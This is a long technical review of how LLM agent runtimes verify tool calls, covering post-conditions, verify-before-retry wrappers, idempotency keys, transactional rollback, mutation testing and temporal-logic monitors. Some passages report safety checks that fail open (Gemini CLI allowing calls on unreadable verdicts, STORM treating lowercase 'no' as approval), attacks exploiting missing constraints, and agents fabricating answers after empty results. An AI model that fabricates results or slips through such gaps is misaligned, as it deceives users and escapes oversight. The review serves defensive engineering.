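Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate with four models on ToolBench, a large collection of tasks for public web services, and on three of the six domains of MCP-Universe, whose tasks use real running servers. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 35.5% of the location tasks, 45.5% of the repository tasks and 90.0% of the finance tasks. The best competing method, ToolChain*, which plans chains of dependent calls, completed 30.0%, 39.4% and 85.0%.

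To find out what the contracts contributed, Liu and colleagues switched off parts of them for two of the models. These are the mean success rates over the three MCP-Universe domains:

| Version of ToolGate | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| Without pre-conditions | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| Without post-conditions | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Without either | 37.6% | 27.2% |

Removing the post-conditions hurt performance more than removing the pre-conditions. This was true for both models and for every pass rate on ToolBench, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping bad results away from the model, because a rejection also makes the runtime try another tool, and removing the post-conditions removes that second attempt too.

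The sample is small, with 118 tasks listed in the appendix (45 location, 33 repository and 40 finance). With GPT-5.2, the full system solved about 67, compared with about 62 without pre-conditions and 54 without post-conditions. If the runs were independent, the gap between 67 and 54 would be about 1.65 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of two. A task-by-task comparison could give a clearer result, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

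Some of the scores are also hard to explain. In the main results, every repository score is a multiple of 1/33 and every finance score is a multiple of 1/40, as expected from single runs. But GPT-5.2's repository score without pre-conditions is 41.5%, while 13 solved tasks would give 39.4% and 14 would give 42.4%. Its finance score without post-conditions is 79.6%, which is impossible for a single run of 40 tasks. The main results also include a location score of 18.87%, which would mean about 8.5 of 45 tasks. Averages over several runs could produce such scores, but the paper mentions no repeated runs. If some versions ran more often than others, the comparison between them is less reliable than it looks.

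The contracts stopped 29.4% of requested calls on MCP-Universe. Pre-conditions blocked 17.6% before they ran, and post-conditions rejected the results of another 11.8%, or about one in seven of the results returned. The 11.8% consists of empty or null results (6.3% of all requests), results that did not meet a condition on their meaning (3.7%) and results inconsistent with the state update (1.8%).

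Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the pre-condition figure doesn't fit their published algorithm. They attribute 8.4 of the 17.6 points to invented values, such as file identifiers that don't exist, and 5.1 points to wrongly formatted requests. But in the algorithm, the runtime tests P before it generates the arguments, so P couldn't have caught a bad argument. The software that produced the results probably worked differently.

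Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected results were wrong or how many wrong results passed, so none of these percentages is a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

### Correct results that ToolGate rejects

More than half of the post-condition rejections were for empty or null results. The rule is useful because services often return a success code with an empty list when something has gone wrong, and Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated an answer in about a fifth of such runs. But an empty result can also be correct. Before recording invoice 4471, a careful agent searches the ledger for it to avoid a duplicate. If the invoice isn't there, the search should return an empty list. ToolGate would reject that result, exclude the search tool and try others. If they all correctly found nothing, the task would fail.

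Liu and colleagues' own video-search example doesn't follow the rule. Its post-condition requires the `results` field to be a list and every video in it to have a title and a web address. An empty list passes because it has no videos to check.

Q can only be true or false, but "unknown" would be a better verdict on an unexpected empty result. A verifier could then search for an invoice it knows is in the ledger. If the tool finds that one, its empty result for invoice 4471 becomes more believable. If it doesn't, the search is probably broken.

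Another example contract, for a simplified tool called `ListFiles`, has a deeper flaw. Its pre-condition requires M to contain a model of the file system that includes the current directory. Its post-condition is, in effect,

r = LookupDir(M[fs], d),

where d is the current directory and M[fs] is the stored model of the file system. The tool's answer must therefore equal the listing that the runtime already has. If the stored model is up to date, the call adds no information. If another program has created a file in the meantime, the tool returns the correct new listing and the runtime rejects it. The update step stores accepted listings under a separate key and leaves M[fs] as it was, so a stale model would stay stale. Liu and colleagues use this contract only to illustrate their notation, but any check against known state can fail in the same way if it requires equality with something that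 the tool is supposed to find out.

Tools that write are riskier still, because discarding a tool's response doesn't undo what the tool wrote. Suppose `record_invoice` books the entry correctly but omits the status from its reply. ToolGate rejects the reply and leaves M unchanged, so the invoice is in the ledger but not in M. The runtime then tries the next tool that can record invoices, which may book invoice 4471 a second time.

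## Checking the effect on the outside world

If a verifier reads the ledger and the entry for invoice 4471 is missing or wrong, the runtime has to decide what to do next. Mansoor and colleagues designed their method for four failures, and the consequences of repeating the call differ among them.

| Failure | Response | Ledger | If the agent simply calls again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | Timeout error | Complete entry | Second entry |
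| Delayed visibility | Timeout or success | Complete entry, but a lagging copy doesn't show it | Second entry, even if the agent looked first |
| Partial success | Often success | Entry without an amount | Possibly a complete entry beside the broken one |
| Stale conflict | Error | A colleague's newer version of the record | The same error, or the loss of the colleague's change |

After a stale conflict, the agent should read the record again before it does anything else. If a colleague has already booked the invoice, the agent doesn't need to make another call.

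### Verify before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues put a wrapper of ordinary code between the agent and each tool. After an ambiguous response such as a timeout, the wrapper runs the verifier and repeats the call only if the verdict is "fail". If the verdict is "unknown", the wrapper waits and reads again (*polling*).

The repeated call carries the same *idempotency key* as the original. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a status to RECORDED is idempotent, but adding a ledger entry is not. A server that supports keys remembers which ones it has processed and does not carry out the same request again. The wrapper computes the key as

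k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket),

where the hash function condenses its inputs into a short code, the payload is the call's arguments, and the timestamp bucket is the time rounded to some interval.

The choice of interval is a compromise. With one-hour buckets, an agent that calls the tool at 10:59 and again after restarting at 11:01 produces two different keys, so the server books the invoice twice. With one-day buckets, two genuine transfers of 50 euros to the same supplier on the same day could share a key, and the server would drop the second.

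### The algorithm as printed

The published algorithm works as follows, with N as the maximum number of retries:

1. The wrapper sends the call with key k.
2. It reads the response. If this is a clear success or a definite failure, the wrapper returns that result and stops.
3. If the response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and runs the verifier.
4. On a pass, it returns success. On a fail, it sends the call again with key k. On "unknown", it does nothing yet.
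5. It goes back to step 2. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, it returns failure.

The verifier never runs after a success response. If the accounting service creates the row, omits the amount and reports success, the wrapper reports success too. Mansoor and colleagues wrote their invoice post-condition to catch this kind of incomplete entry, but the algorithm as printed would not check the post-condition in this case.

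With N = 1, the value in their experiments, the loop also ends too early. Suppose the first request times out without reaching the ledger. The wrapper waits, finds no entry and calls the tool again, and this time the tool records the invoice. The only round is now over, so the wrapper returns failure without reading the second response. The agent may then tell the bookkeeper that the booking failed, or call the tool again. The wrapper also returns failure after an "unknown" verdict, instead of polling the ledger.

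The software behind the experiment may handle these cases correctly. The reported success rates wouldn't show whether it does, because they depend on the final state of the simulated world, not on what the wrapper returned.

A safer version would run the verifier after every response, check once more after the last retry, and count polls separately from retries. It should also check calls that appear to have failed. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave agents a server error after the write had gone through. Two weaker models duplicated the write in 47% of those runs, and six stronger ones did so in 8%.

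### Results of the wrapper experiment

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator, with Gemini Flash-Lite as the agent. One task was the invoice task, and the other was to create a customer record, set its status to ACTIVE and send exactly one welcome message. At the high fault level, the probabilities were 35% for a timeout, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for a conflict. Each cell had 25 runs, with the same sequence of faults for both methods.

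| Task | Fault level | Success, retry only | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, wrapper | p for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
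| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wrapper had no effect. The reduction in duplicates is significant at the 5% level in four of the six rows, although Mansoor and colleagues claim in their summary that it is significant in all six. Duplicates fell in every row, so the two exceptions are probably due to the small samples. The gain in success is significant only for the customer task at the high fault level.

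The baseline agent was deliberately prompted to retry failed calls without checking the external state and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore shows how much harm blind retries do, but not how much the wrapper would help an agent that already checks.

The success figures are also hard to interpret. At the high fault level, the wrapped agent completed the customer task in every run, yet 20% of its runs contained a duplicate. If success required exactly one welcome message, the duplicates must have been something else, such as a second customer record. But the printed post-condition for this task tests only the customer's status and activation time, so a customer with three welcome messages would pass. (It also compares the status with "activate" instead of ACTIVE.)

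A separate test of the customer task at the medium fault level compared three versions. The retry-only agent succeeded in about 58% of runs and had a duplicate rate of about 42%. An agent that verified but never retried succeeded in about 80%, with a duplicate rate of about 20%, and the full wrapper succeeded in about 72%, with a duplicate rate of about 28%. The two rates add up to 100% for each version, so a duplicate apparently did count as a failure in this test.

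Mansoor and colleagues conclude that verification matters more than retrying. The gap between 80% and 72% is weak evidence that retries do harm, since it would be only about one standard error even with 50 runs per version. Never retrying works well if the action was completed in most cases where the call timed out, but it leaves the invoice unbooked if the request never arrived.

### When a missing entry does not prove failure

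The wrapper retries if the verifier finds no entry, but an entry can be missing for several reasons. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test of how models decide whether to retry, distinguish three situations in which a lookup after a timeout returns "not found". For the invoice, these lead to the following numbers of entries:

| State of the original call | Repeat with the original key | Repeat with no key or a new one | No repeat |
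|---|---|---|---|
| Ended without booking anything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Still running, will book later | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Already booked, but not yet visible | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Liu, Liu and Lu consider a retry justified only if the original key still protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the original call ended without an effect and cannot have one later. An empty result from a lagging copy shows neither, so the verdict should be "unknown".

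Li proves that without a key, reading the ledger cannot always show whether to resend a request. Suppose the request times out. In one case it never executes, and in another it executes after a delay δ. A policy that relies only on reading the ledger must resend the request by some time T in the first case, or the invoice will never be booked. If δ is longer than T plus the time new entries take to become visible, the ledger looks the same in both cases until T. The policy therefore resends the request in the second case too, and the ledger contains two entries once the original executes.

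Li also measured how often this happens, using LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services. When the server completed the write but its acknowledgement was lost, the six stronger models created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they created duplicates in 56% of runs. The models usually read the state before retrying, but the original write had not yet happened.

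A version of Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper made little difference in LIMBO. The share of faulted runs in which every action happened exactly once stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose from 59% to 62% for mai-code-1.1-flash, the weakest of the four models in that comparison. Most of these models were already checking before they retried, and the wrapper's read, like their own checks, couldn't reveal a request still in progress.

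A more elaborate wrapper made one model, GPT-6 Sol, less careful. After being told that the wrapper would verify before any identical retry, the model asked the human operator for help less often, and duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

Waiting before the check works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With the fixed 90-second delay, a wrapper that waited 120 seconds achieved exactly-once results in 99% of runs, compared with 43% for one that waited 60 seconds. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved them in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Li notes that few services document a maximum delay.

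### Who keeps the key

With idempotency keys, agents can retry without waiting. When Li let every write accept a key and changed nothing else, duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models. Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key in 432 cases, none of which created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry.

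Keys also protect against redelivery, in which the network delivers one request twice and the response shows an ordinary success. A check after the call cannot prevent the second entry, but a post-condition that requires exactly one entry would detect it.

The runtime should keep the key, because a model may choose the wrong one. In RetryBench, Liu, Liu and Lu gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and an invalid one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

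The protection also expires. According to *Idempotent requests* in Stripe's payment documentation, the server can delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and after that it treats any reuse of the key as a new request. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a 30-minute window for its billing system. An agent that resumes a task there an hour later could therefore create a duplicate even if it reuses the original key.

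An idempotency key also doesn't necessarily repair a partial success. If the server replays its first response when it receives the same key again, the invoice entry will still lack its amount. Li proves that keys are sufficient, assuming that an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped.

For many tools, the runtime has no standard way to find out whether they accept an idempotency key. In the Model Context Protocol, a server can use `idempotentHint` to declare that repeating a call is safe. But none of the protocol's standard annotations supplies a key or names a way to look up an earlier call's outcome (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*). A tool can accept a key as an ordinary argument, but developers then have to check each tool separately to find out. In the paper's census of 98,291 tools on public servers, 26% had no annotations.

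### Effects without a read-back or an undo

Some services offer no way to check whether a write took effect. For example, one of LIMBO's social platforms accepts posts but cannot list them. Yet the stronger models were less likely to duplicate a write they could not check (13%) than a non-idempotent write they could check (28–31%). They consulted the operator in 87% of the cases they could not check, whereas they relied too much on readable but incomplete records. The simulated operator always had the correct answer, but a real one, such as a bookkeeper, may not.

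If nobody can establish the outcome, every way of finishing the task is risky. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that tries to pay an invoice and receives no acknowledgement. It may pay the supplier twice if it tries again, leave the supplier unpaid if it carries on, or claim back money it never paid if it requests a refund to be safe.

Even a known error may be impossible to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly: a full record of that state, permission to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An agent may be able to delete a wrong ledger entry but not undo an email that a supplier has already read.

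An undo can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, let another writer change it, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The file returned to its original state, but the other writer's changes were gone. An undo would avoid this if it restored the file only when nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, or if it merged the versions and stopped when changes overlapped.

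### Holding effects back until the task is complete

Since some actions have no undo, a runtime can delay them until the rest of the task has succeeded. Databases have long grouped changes into *transactions*, which either take effect together (commit) or not at all (abort). Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, adapt this idea to agents. A small adapter for each tool places its effects in one of three main classes:

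- **Reversible:** the tool acts at once, and the adapter supplies an action that undoes it. A ledger entry with a matching deletion could belong here.
- **Bufferable:** the runtime keeps the change to itself until commit, as with a write to a local file.
- **Irreversible:** the adapter holds the call back and tells the agent that it is queued. Emails and bank transfers belong here.

Suppose the agent records invoice 4471 and then emails the supplier. Atomix lets the tool book the entry but holds the email. Once all calls have returned, the runtime *seals* the transaction T, so that nothing can join it. It then waits for earlier work on the same accounts, using the rule

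frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or may have changed.

Here e(T) is the transaction's place in a logical order of events, and frontier(r) is the point in that order up to which all work on r has finished. When the condition holds, Atomix commits and sends the email. If a step fails, Atomix discards the email and deletes the entry.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leftover or duplicate effects, while six of the seven competing methods completed 0–7%. The seventh, which restores a saved checkpoint and replays calls, did practically as well as Atomix, completing 16 of 30 (53%).

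Atomix's advantage over checkpoints was clearer for irreversible actions. In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, the checkpoint method sent 200, and a method that relies on undoing completed steps sent 400. Two other methods also sent none but required more code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, Atomix sent 300 emails.

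Other systems use similar mechanisms. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps local changes in a shadow copy and outgoing messages in an outbox until the runtime has validated the whole task. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, each reversible tool first saves what it would need to undo its action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

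Atomix cannot make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If it sends a payment and the mail server then fails permanently, the payment remains but the confirmation email is never sent. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that preventing this would require support from the tools themselves. Coworkers can also see a reversible ledger entry, and act on it, before Atomix keeps or reverses it.

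Atomix also does not verify that the agent's work is correct, so it would commit an entry for 12,500 euros just as it would one for 1,250. Developers can attach a check that runs just before commit and can stop the transaction, but they have to write the post-condition themselves.

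## Where post-conditions come from and how to test them

A developer can write post-conditions by hand, or a model or another tool can derive them from the service's documentation, recordings of earlier calls or the user's instruction. For the invoice, these sources lead to different conditions and mistakes.

| Source | A condition it could give for the invoice | A mistake it could bring in |
|---|---|---|
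| A developer | Exactly one entry has the invoice number in the call | The developer forgets the currency |
| Documentation | The amount is a number above zero | The documentation describes an older version of the service |
| Recorded calls | The currency is always EUR | The verifier rejects the first correct invoice in dollars |
| The user's instruction | The entry has number 4471 and amount 1,250 | A model misreads the instruction |

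### Writing conditions by hand

Developers who can't see a service's code have to rely on its documentation, which may not match what the code does. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* looked for such mismatches in 34 tools from four test environments for agents. For most of these tools, a person or a model read the documentation and turned the behavior it described into a contract, noting which passage each clause came from. A program then called the tool and compared the state of the simulated world before and after the call.

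The researchers later audited twelve more tools from AgentDojo, one of the four environments. According to the documentation for one of these, `cancel_calendar_event`, a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar. The tool only changes the event's status to cancelled, and the two tools that list events still return it. A post-condition based on the documentation therefore fails, but the failure doesn't show whether the documentation or the code is wrong. The maintainers could hide cancelled events or remove the claim from the documentation, and the researchers would accept either repair.

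The researchers confirmed seven defects among the original 34 tools and found one more in a grading program. They eventually covered all 25 AgentDojo tools that change something, and at least 5 of these did not work as documented. The tools are simulated, and the researchers chose two of the four environments because they already knew of defects there, so defects may be more or less common in commercial services.

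The clearest case was MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records. Its tool returns "executed successfully" for each write, but the software never writes anything. The maintainers disclosed this simplification in their paper but not in anything the agent can read. A post-condition that read the record back would fail on every write. The environment's grader instead accepts the success message as evidence.

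Two people may also turn the same sentence into different conditions. The researchers had two sets of model sessions independently write contracts for some of the tools, and the verdicts agreed in 98 of 99 comparisons. But both sets came from the same model family, so both could easily have misread a sentence in the same way.

### Deriving conditions from documentation and recorded calls

*SATORI* (Alonso, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) automated the reading of documentation for web services. For each field in a service's reply, the system uses a language model to answer a fixed set of questions from the field's name and description, such as whether the field has a minimum value or a limited set of values. For example, the business directory Yelp describes its price field as one of four strings, from "$" to "$$$$", and SATORI turns this into a check that runs on every reply.

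An older system, AGORA+, searches recorded requests and replies for properties that always held, such as a country code having two letters. Alonso and colleagues compared it with SATORI on 17 operations of 12 commercial services, using a hand-labelled list of correct checks. On the types of check that both can produce, SATORI achieved an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of 74.3% and AGORA+ 69.3%. Together, the two systems found 90% of the checks on the list, so neither source replaces the other.

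If recordings lack variety, the system treats a coincidence as a rule, and if they contain wrong replies, it may learn those as normal. Recordings also take time to collect. *RESTOR* (2026), a later system, avoids them because a new feature has almost none. Documentation is available from the first day, but the model can use only what the field names and descriptions reveal.

SATORI also tests one field at a time, so it can require an invoice number to have four digits but can't compare it with the number in the request. Alonso and colleagues still found 18 real bugs with SATORI, in services such as GitLab and Vimeo, and 13 with AGORA+.

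To learn what a tool call changes, a system needs recordings of the state of the environment as well as of the tool's replies. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave a model the documentation of 100 invented tools and recordings of the task's state before and after each call. The recordings can show effects that the documentation leaves out, such as an identifier that a later tool needs. An agent completed 100 of 102 tasks (98.0%) with the learned contracts and 101 (99.0%) with handmade ones.

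However, these contracts only list the names of facts that a tool needs or produces. Babu and Iyer use them to decide which tools to show the agent at each step, and names are enough for that. But if a contract only states that `record_invoice` produces "invoice recorded", a verifier can't use it to catch a 1,250 euro invoice recorded as 12,500.

### Generating conditions from the instruction

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) starts from the user's request. One model translates the request into Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules. A second model breaks the goal into steps and gives each a pre-condition and a post-condition. Whenever the agent proposes an action, a Prolog program checks whether earlier steps have established its pre-condition. The program then approves the action, asks the user to confirm it, sends it back for revision or rejects it.

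Their worked example shows how the translation can go wrong. The instruction is to transfer 500 dollars to Alice if the balance exceeds 1,000 dollars. The first model's output includes the threshold of 1,000. The second model's plan drops it and requires only that the balance is *known*. With 600 dollars in the account, the checker would let the transfer through as long as the user confirmed it.

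RefineAct also doesn't test its post-conditions against the outside world. It records a step's post-condition as met once the checker has approved the action. If `record_invoice` then timed out before reaching the ledger, RefineAct would still count invoice 4471 as recorded, and its final check would let the agent report success. A developer could fix this by keeping the generated conditions and testing them against the ledger after the call.

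In 144 tasks with simulated tools, the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the generated conditions. The checker sent 21% of proposed actions for confirmation, and the confirmation step that RefineAct inserts already contains an approval, which a real user might have refused. The paper also names two models as the agent, GPT-4o-mini in one place and o1 in another. Batole and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can miss what the user meant, but they don't measure how often this happens.

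### Conditions in a proof language

A stricter notation removes ambiguity from a condition but doesn't make it correct. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A model writes pre- and post-conditions for each step of a planned workflow. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish each step's pre-conditions.

The proof assumes that if a step's pre-conditions hold, the agent can carry it out so that its post-conditions hold too. Wang and colleagues call this assumption *LLMExec*. The proof can reveal that a plan emails a booking number that no earlier step produces, but not that the booking timed out, because it assumes that each step works.

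A later stage tests this assumption on the record of an actual run, in one of three ways:

- Lean evaluates conditions that it can compute, such as whether a text follows a given schema.
- Python programs test conditions that depend on something outside Lean, such as whether a web address responds.
- A model judges conditions that exist only in ordinary language.

People reviewed all 1,460 conditions that the model had written for 12 workflows and found errors in 36 (2.5%), about three per workflow. All 36 were too weak, and correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed. The 2.5% doesn't include conditions that the model failed to write. If the same held for a runtime verifier, its generated conditions would cause missed failures but few false alarms, so a developer who only looked into false alarms would never find the errors.

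Workflows that passed Lean's check solved 58% of a set of hard programming tasks, compared with 43% for those that failed the check, but each group contained only three workflows.

### What developers check in real agents

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the checks at 496 *call sites* in 40 popular open-source agents. A call site is a place where a program sends a request to a model and uses its reply. The paper's post-conditions apply to the model's reply (for example, that it names a tool the program offered), not to a tool's result. The figures show how well developers write checks of this kind, so they don't tell us how many tool calls lack a post-condition.

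Weng and colleagues rank constraints by how strongly the program enforces them:

- **Prompt-only:** the program asks the model to comply and never checks. An example is a prompt that says to book each invoice only once.
- **Code-checked:** the program tests the constraint and rejects or repairs anything that breaks it, for example by counting the entries for invoice 4471.
- **Capability-bound:** breaking the constraint is impossible. An agent without a tool for deleting entries can't delete one, and a ledger that refuses a second entry with the same number can't contain a duplicate.

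Weng and colleagues judged whether the checks were good enough by comparing them with a standard that didn't come from the code. One model described the purpose of each call site, and a second, which never saw the code, worked out the constraints the call site needed. A third listed the constraints the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers then checked every comparison.

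Code tested 97% of the post-conditions that the programs had, but the programs failed to meet 72% of the post-conditions they needed. Across all types of constraint, 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every constraint on their list. The 5.3% figure is strict because a single partly covered constraint fails a call site, and partial coverage was the most common gap. Other analysts might also have listed somewhat different constraints.

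A check can achieve little if it tests the wrong condition. The coding agent Codewhale runs part of a model's reply as Python code if the reply contains a certain marker. In one test, the model refused a request and mentioned the marker in its explanation, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code. Its check tested whether the reply contained code, not whether anyone had approved running it.

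Weng and colleagues could trigger harmful behaviour caused by missing constraints in 38 cases. Enforcing the constraint in code stopped the original attack in all 38, but a variant or another route remained possible in 15.

### Testing a post-condition by planting faults

A developer can find out what a post-condition misses by breaking the tool on purpose, which is called *mutation testing*. Suppose a test copy of the accounting system contains no invoices and one supplier record. The developer makes `record_invoice` do something wrong, calls it for invoice 4471 and runs the post-condition. Each column below adds a requirement to the previous one.

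| Planted fault | A row exists | It has this number and amount | There is exactly one, in euros | Nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No row | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Number 4417 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Amount 12,500 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Two identical rows | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 1,250 dollars | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
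| Correct row, but the supplier's bank details change | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The third condition should first count the rows for invoice 4471, require exactly one, and then test that row's amount and currency. If it counted only the rows with the right invoice number and amount, it would miss a second entry for 4471 with a different amount.

The last condition looks complete only because of which faults the table includes. An entry for the wrong supplier would pass all four conditions. People who write both the conditions and the faults tend to forget the same things in both. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* therefore also used a program that changed the code of a small practice environment without regard to the tools' contracts. Of 229 changes that affected a tool's behaviour, 225 went undetected, and no clause covered 119 of those.

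The checker also often missed faults that the researchers had designed to break their own clauses. In the real tools, it caught 11 of the 44 planted faults that they could score. For 29 of the 33 misses, a suitable clause existed but no test call triggered the fault. Suppose a faulty tool drops the last digit only from amounts above 10,000 euros. A test with 1,250 euros passes, however good the post-condition is. A runtime verifier avoids this problem because it checks the real calls, including the one for 12,500 euros. When measuring a post-condition's miss rate, the developer should therefore confirm that each planted fault changed the result and leave out those that didn't.

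The developer also needs correct calls that look suspicious, to measure false alarms. The researchers prepared five harmless cases, and their checker wrongly flagged two. In one, the call set a passenger's number of bags to the number already booked. Nothing changed, so the checker treated the argument as ignored. For the invoice, good test cases would include a second invoice for the same amount and an entry that becomes visible only after five seconds.

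### Requiring that nothing else changed

A condition that the rest of the world stays the same is called a *frame condition*. For the invoice, it is

S′(x) = S(x) for every record x except the new entry,

where S(x) is the content of record x before the call and S′(x) its content afterwards. Mansoor and colleagues' invoice condition can't express this, because it refers only to S′.

Frame conditions are harder to write than they look. The contract language in the benchmark audit could express that a whole collection of records stayed unchanged, but not that every record except one did. For a tool that cancels a flight reservation, the researchers wanted to require that no other reservation changed, but they could only require that an unrelated collection stayed the same. A tool that also altered another customer's reservation would therefore have passed.

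When it records a correct booking, the accounting system may also update the supplier's balance, a tax total and a log, and a strict frame condition would reject all of these changes. The developer has to list the permitted changes, and an incomplete list causes false alarms. On a live system, changes a colleague makes during the call also cause false alarms.

It may be impractical to copy all the accounts before every call. A simpler check is whether the ledger's total rises by exactly 1,250 euros. This catches most accidental changes to other amounts, but not a change to the supplier's bank details. A reasonable compromise is to test the full frame condition on a copy of the system that nobody else is using, and to compare only the most sensitive records, such as bank details, at runtime.

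### When a model has to judge

Code can't check every post-condition. Suppose the bookkeeper wants the agent to email the supplier and explain why payment is late. Code can check the address and whether the text contains "4471", but not whether the explanation makes sense. Only a model or a person can check that, and a person may not be available for every call.

A faulty program normally gives the same wrong verdict for the same input every time. If a post-condition omits the currency, one planted fault will reveal the omission, and the repair lasts. A model used as a verifier may catch an error in one run and miss it in the next, so each planted fault needs several runs. The developer has to repeat the whole test when the provider changes the model, since the new version may have a different miss rate. If the verifier and the agent are the same model, both may misinterpret the instruction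 in the same way.

One way to stop verdicts from changing is to record the first one and reuse it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a travel agent that may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The client and the travel agency agree in advance on the model and prompt that produce the rating. If the agent asks again about a hotel rated 5, the system returns the recorded 5, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better answer. But a mistaken first rating also stands, because the contract treats it as the truth.

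Developers should give the model only the part of a check that code can't decide. In one of Wang and colleagues' programming runs, the step meant to verify a repair accepted it even though some tests still failed. A program could have read the test results and rejected the repair without using a model.

The code around a model-based verifier can also turn a good judgement into a wrong verdict. Weng and colleagues describe an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, in which a model decides whether a proposed tool call follows a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the call. STORM, a program that writes research articles, uses a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". A lower-case "no" therefore counts as approval. A verifier for the invoice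 should accept only an exact "pass" as a pass and treat an empty or unreadable reply as "unknown".

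## Conditions over several calls and hostile tool outputs

Suppose the bookkeeper also lets the agent pay invoices, up to a total of 2,000 euros a day. The agent pays invoice 4471 for 1,250 euros in the morning and invoice 4480 for 900 euros in the afternoon. Each payment is below 2,000 euros, goes to the right supplier and appears correctly in the ledger, so a post-condition that checks one call at a time passes both, even though together they come to 2,150 euros and exceed the daily limit.

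To catch this, the verifier has to keep a record of earlier calls. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a checker that keeps running counts and totals for each session and compares them with fixed limits. Such a checker could add 900 to 1,250 before the second payment and block the call. But if the total starts at zero in every session, the checker would miss two payments made in separate sessions.

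The developer also has to decide which payments count toward the total. A total of only the payments that the tool confirmed leaves out any that went through after a timeout. It is safer to count each payment when the agent requests it, and to subtract it only if a check establishes that no money moved and none will.

### A monitor over the history of calls

Developers can use *temporal logic* to write rules about a sequence of calls. It adds operators such as "always" and "at some point in the past" to ordinary logic. The runtime sends the monitor a *trace*, an ordered list of events, each with a time and data such as an invoice number. After each event, the monitor tests the rule against the trace so far and gives a verdict.

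One rule for the bookkeeper's agent could be that it may pay an invoice only if the bookkeeper has approved that invoice, for that amount, within the past 24 hours. In symbols:

□ ∀i ∀a (pay(i, a) → ◆[0, 24 h] approve(i, a))

Here □ means "always", ∀i ∀a means "for every invoice number i and amount a", and ◆[0, 24 h] means "at some time in the last 24 hours". The monitor would give these verdicts:

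| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | approve(4471, 1250) | Pass |
| Monday 15:00 | pay(4471, 1250) | Pass |
| Monday 16:00 | pay(4471, 1250) | Pass |
| Tuesday 10:00 | approve(4480, 900) | Pass |
| Tuesday 11:00 | pay(4480, 9000) | Fail: nobody approved this amount |
| Wednesday 12:00 | pay(4471, 1250) | Fail: the approval is 51 hours old |

The payment at 16:00 on Monday is a duplicate. It passes because one approval covers any number of payments within 24 hours, so the developer needs a second rule against paying the same invoice twice.

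The simplest past-time logic can express only the order of true-or-false statements, such as "an approval came before this payment". It can't tie the approval to invoice 4471 or measure 24 hours. The rule above uses *metric first-order temporal logic*, which adds times and data values.

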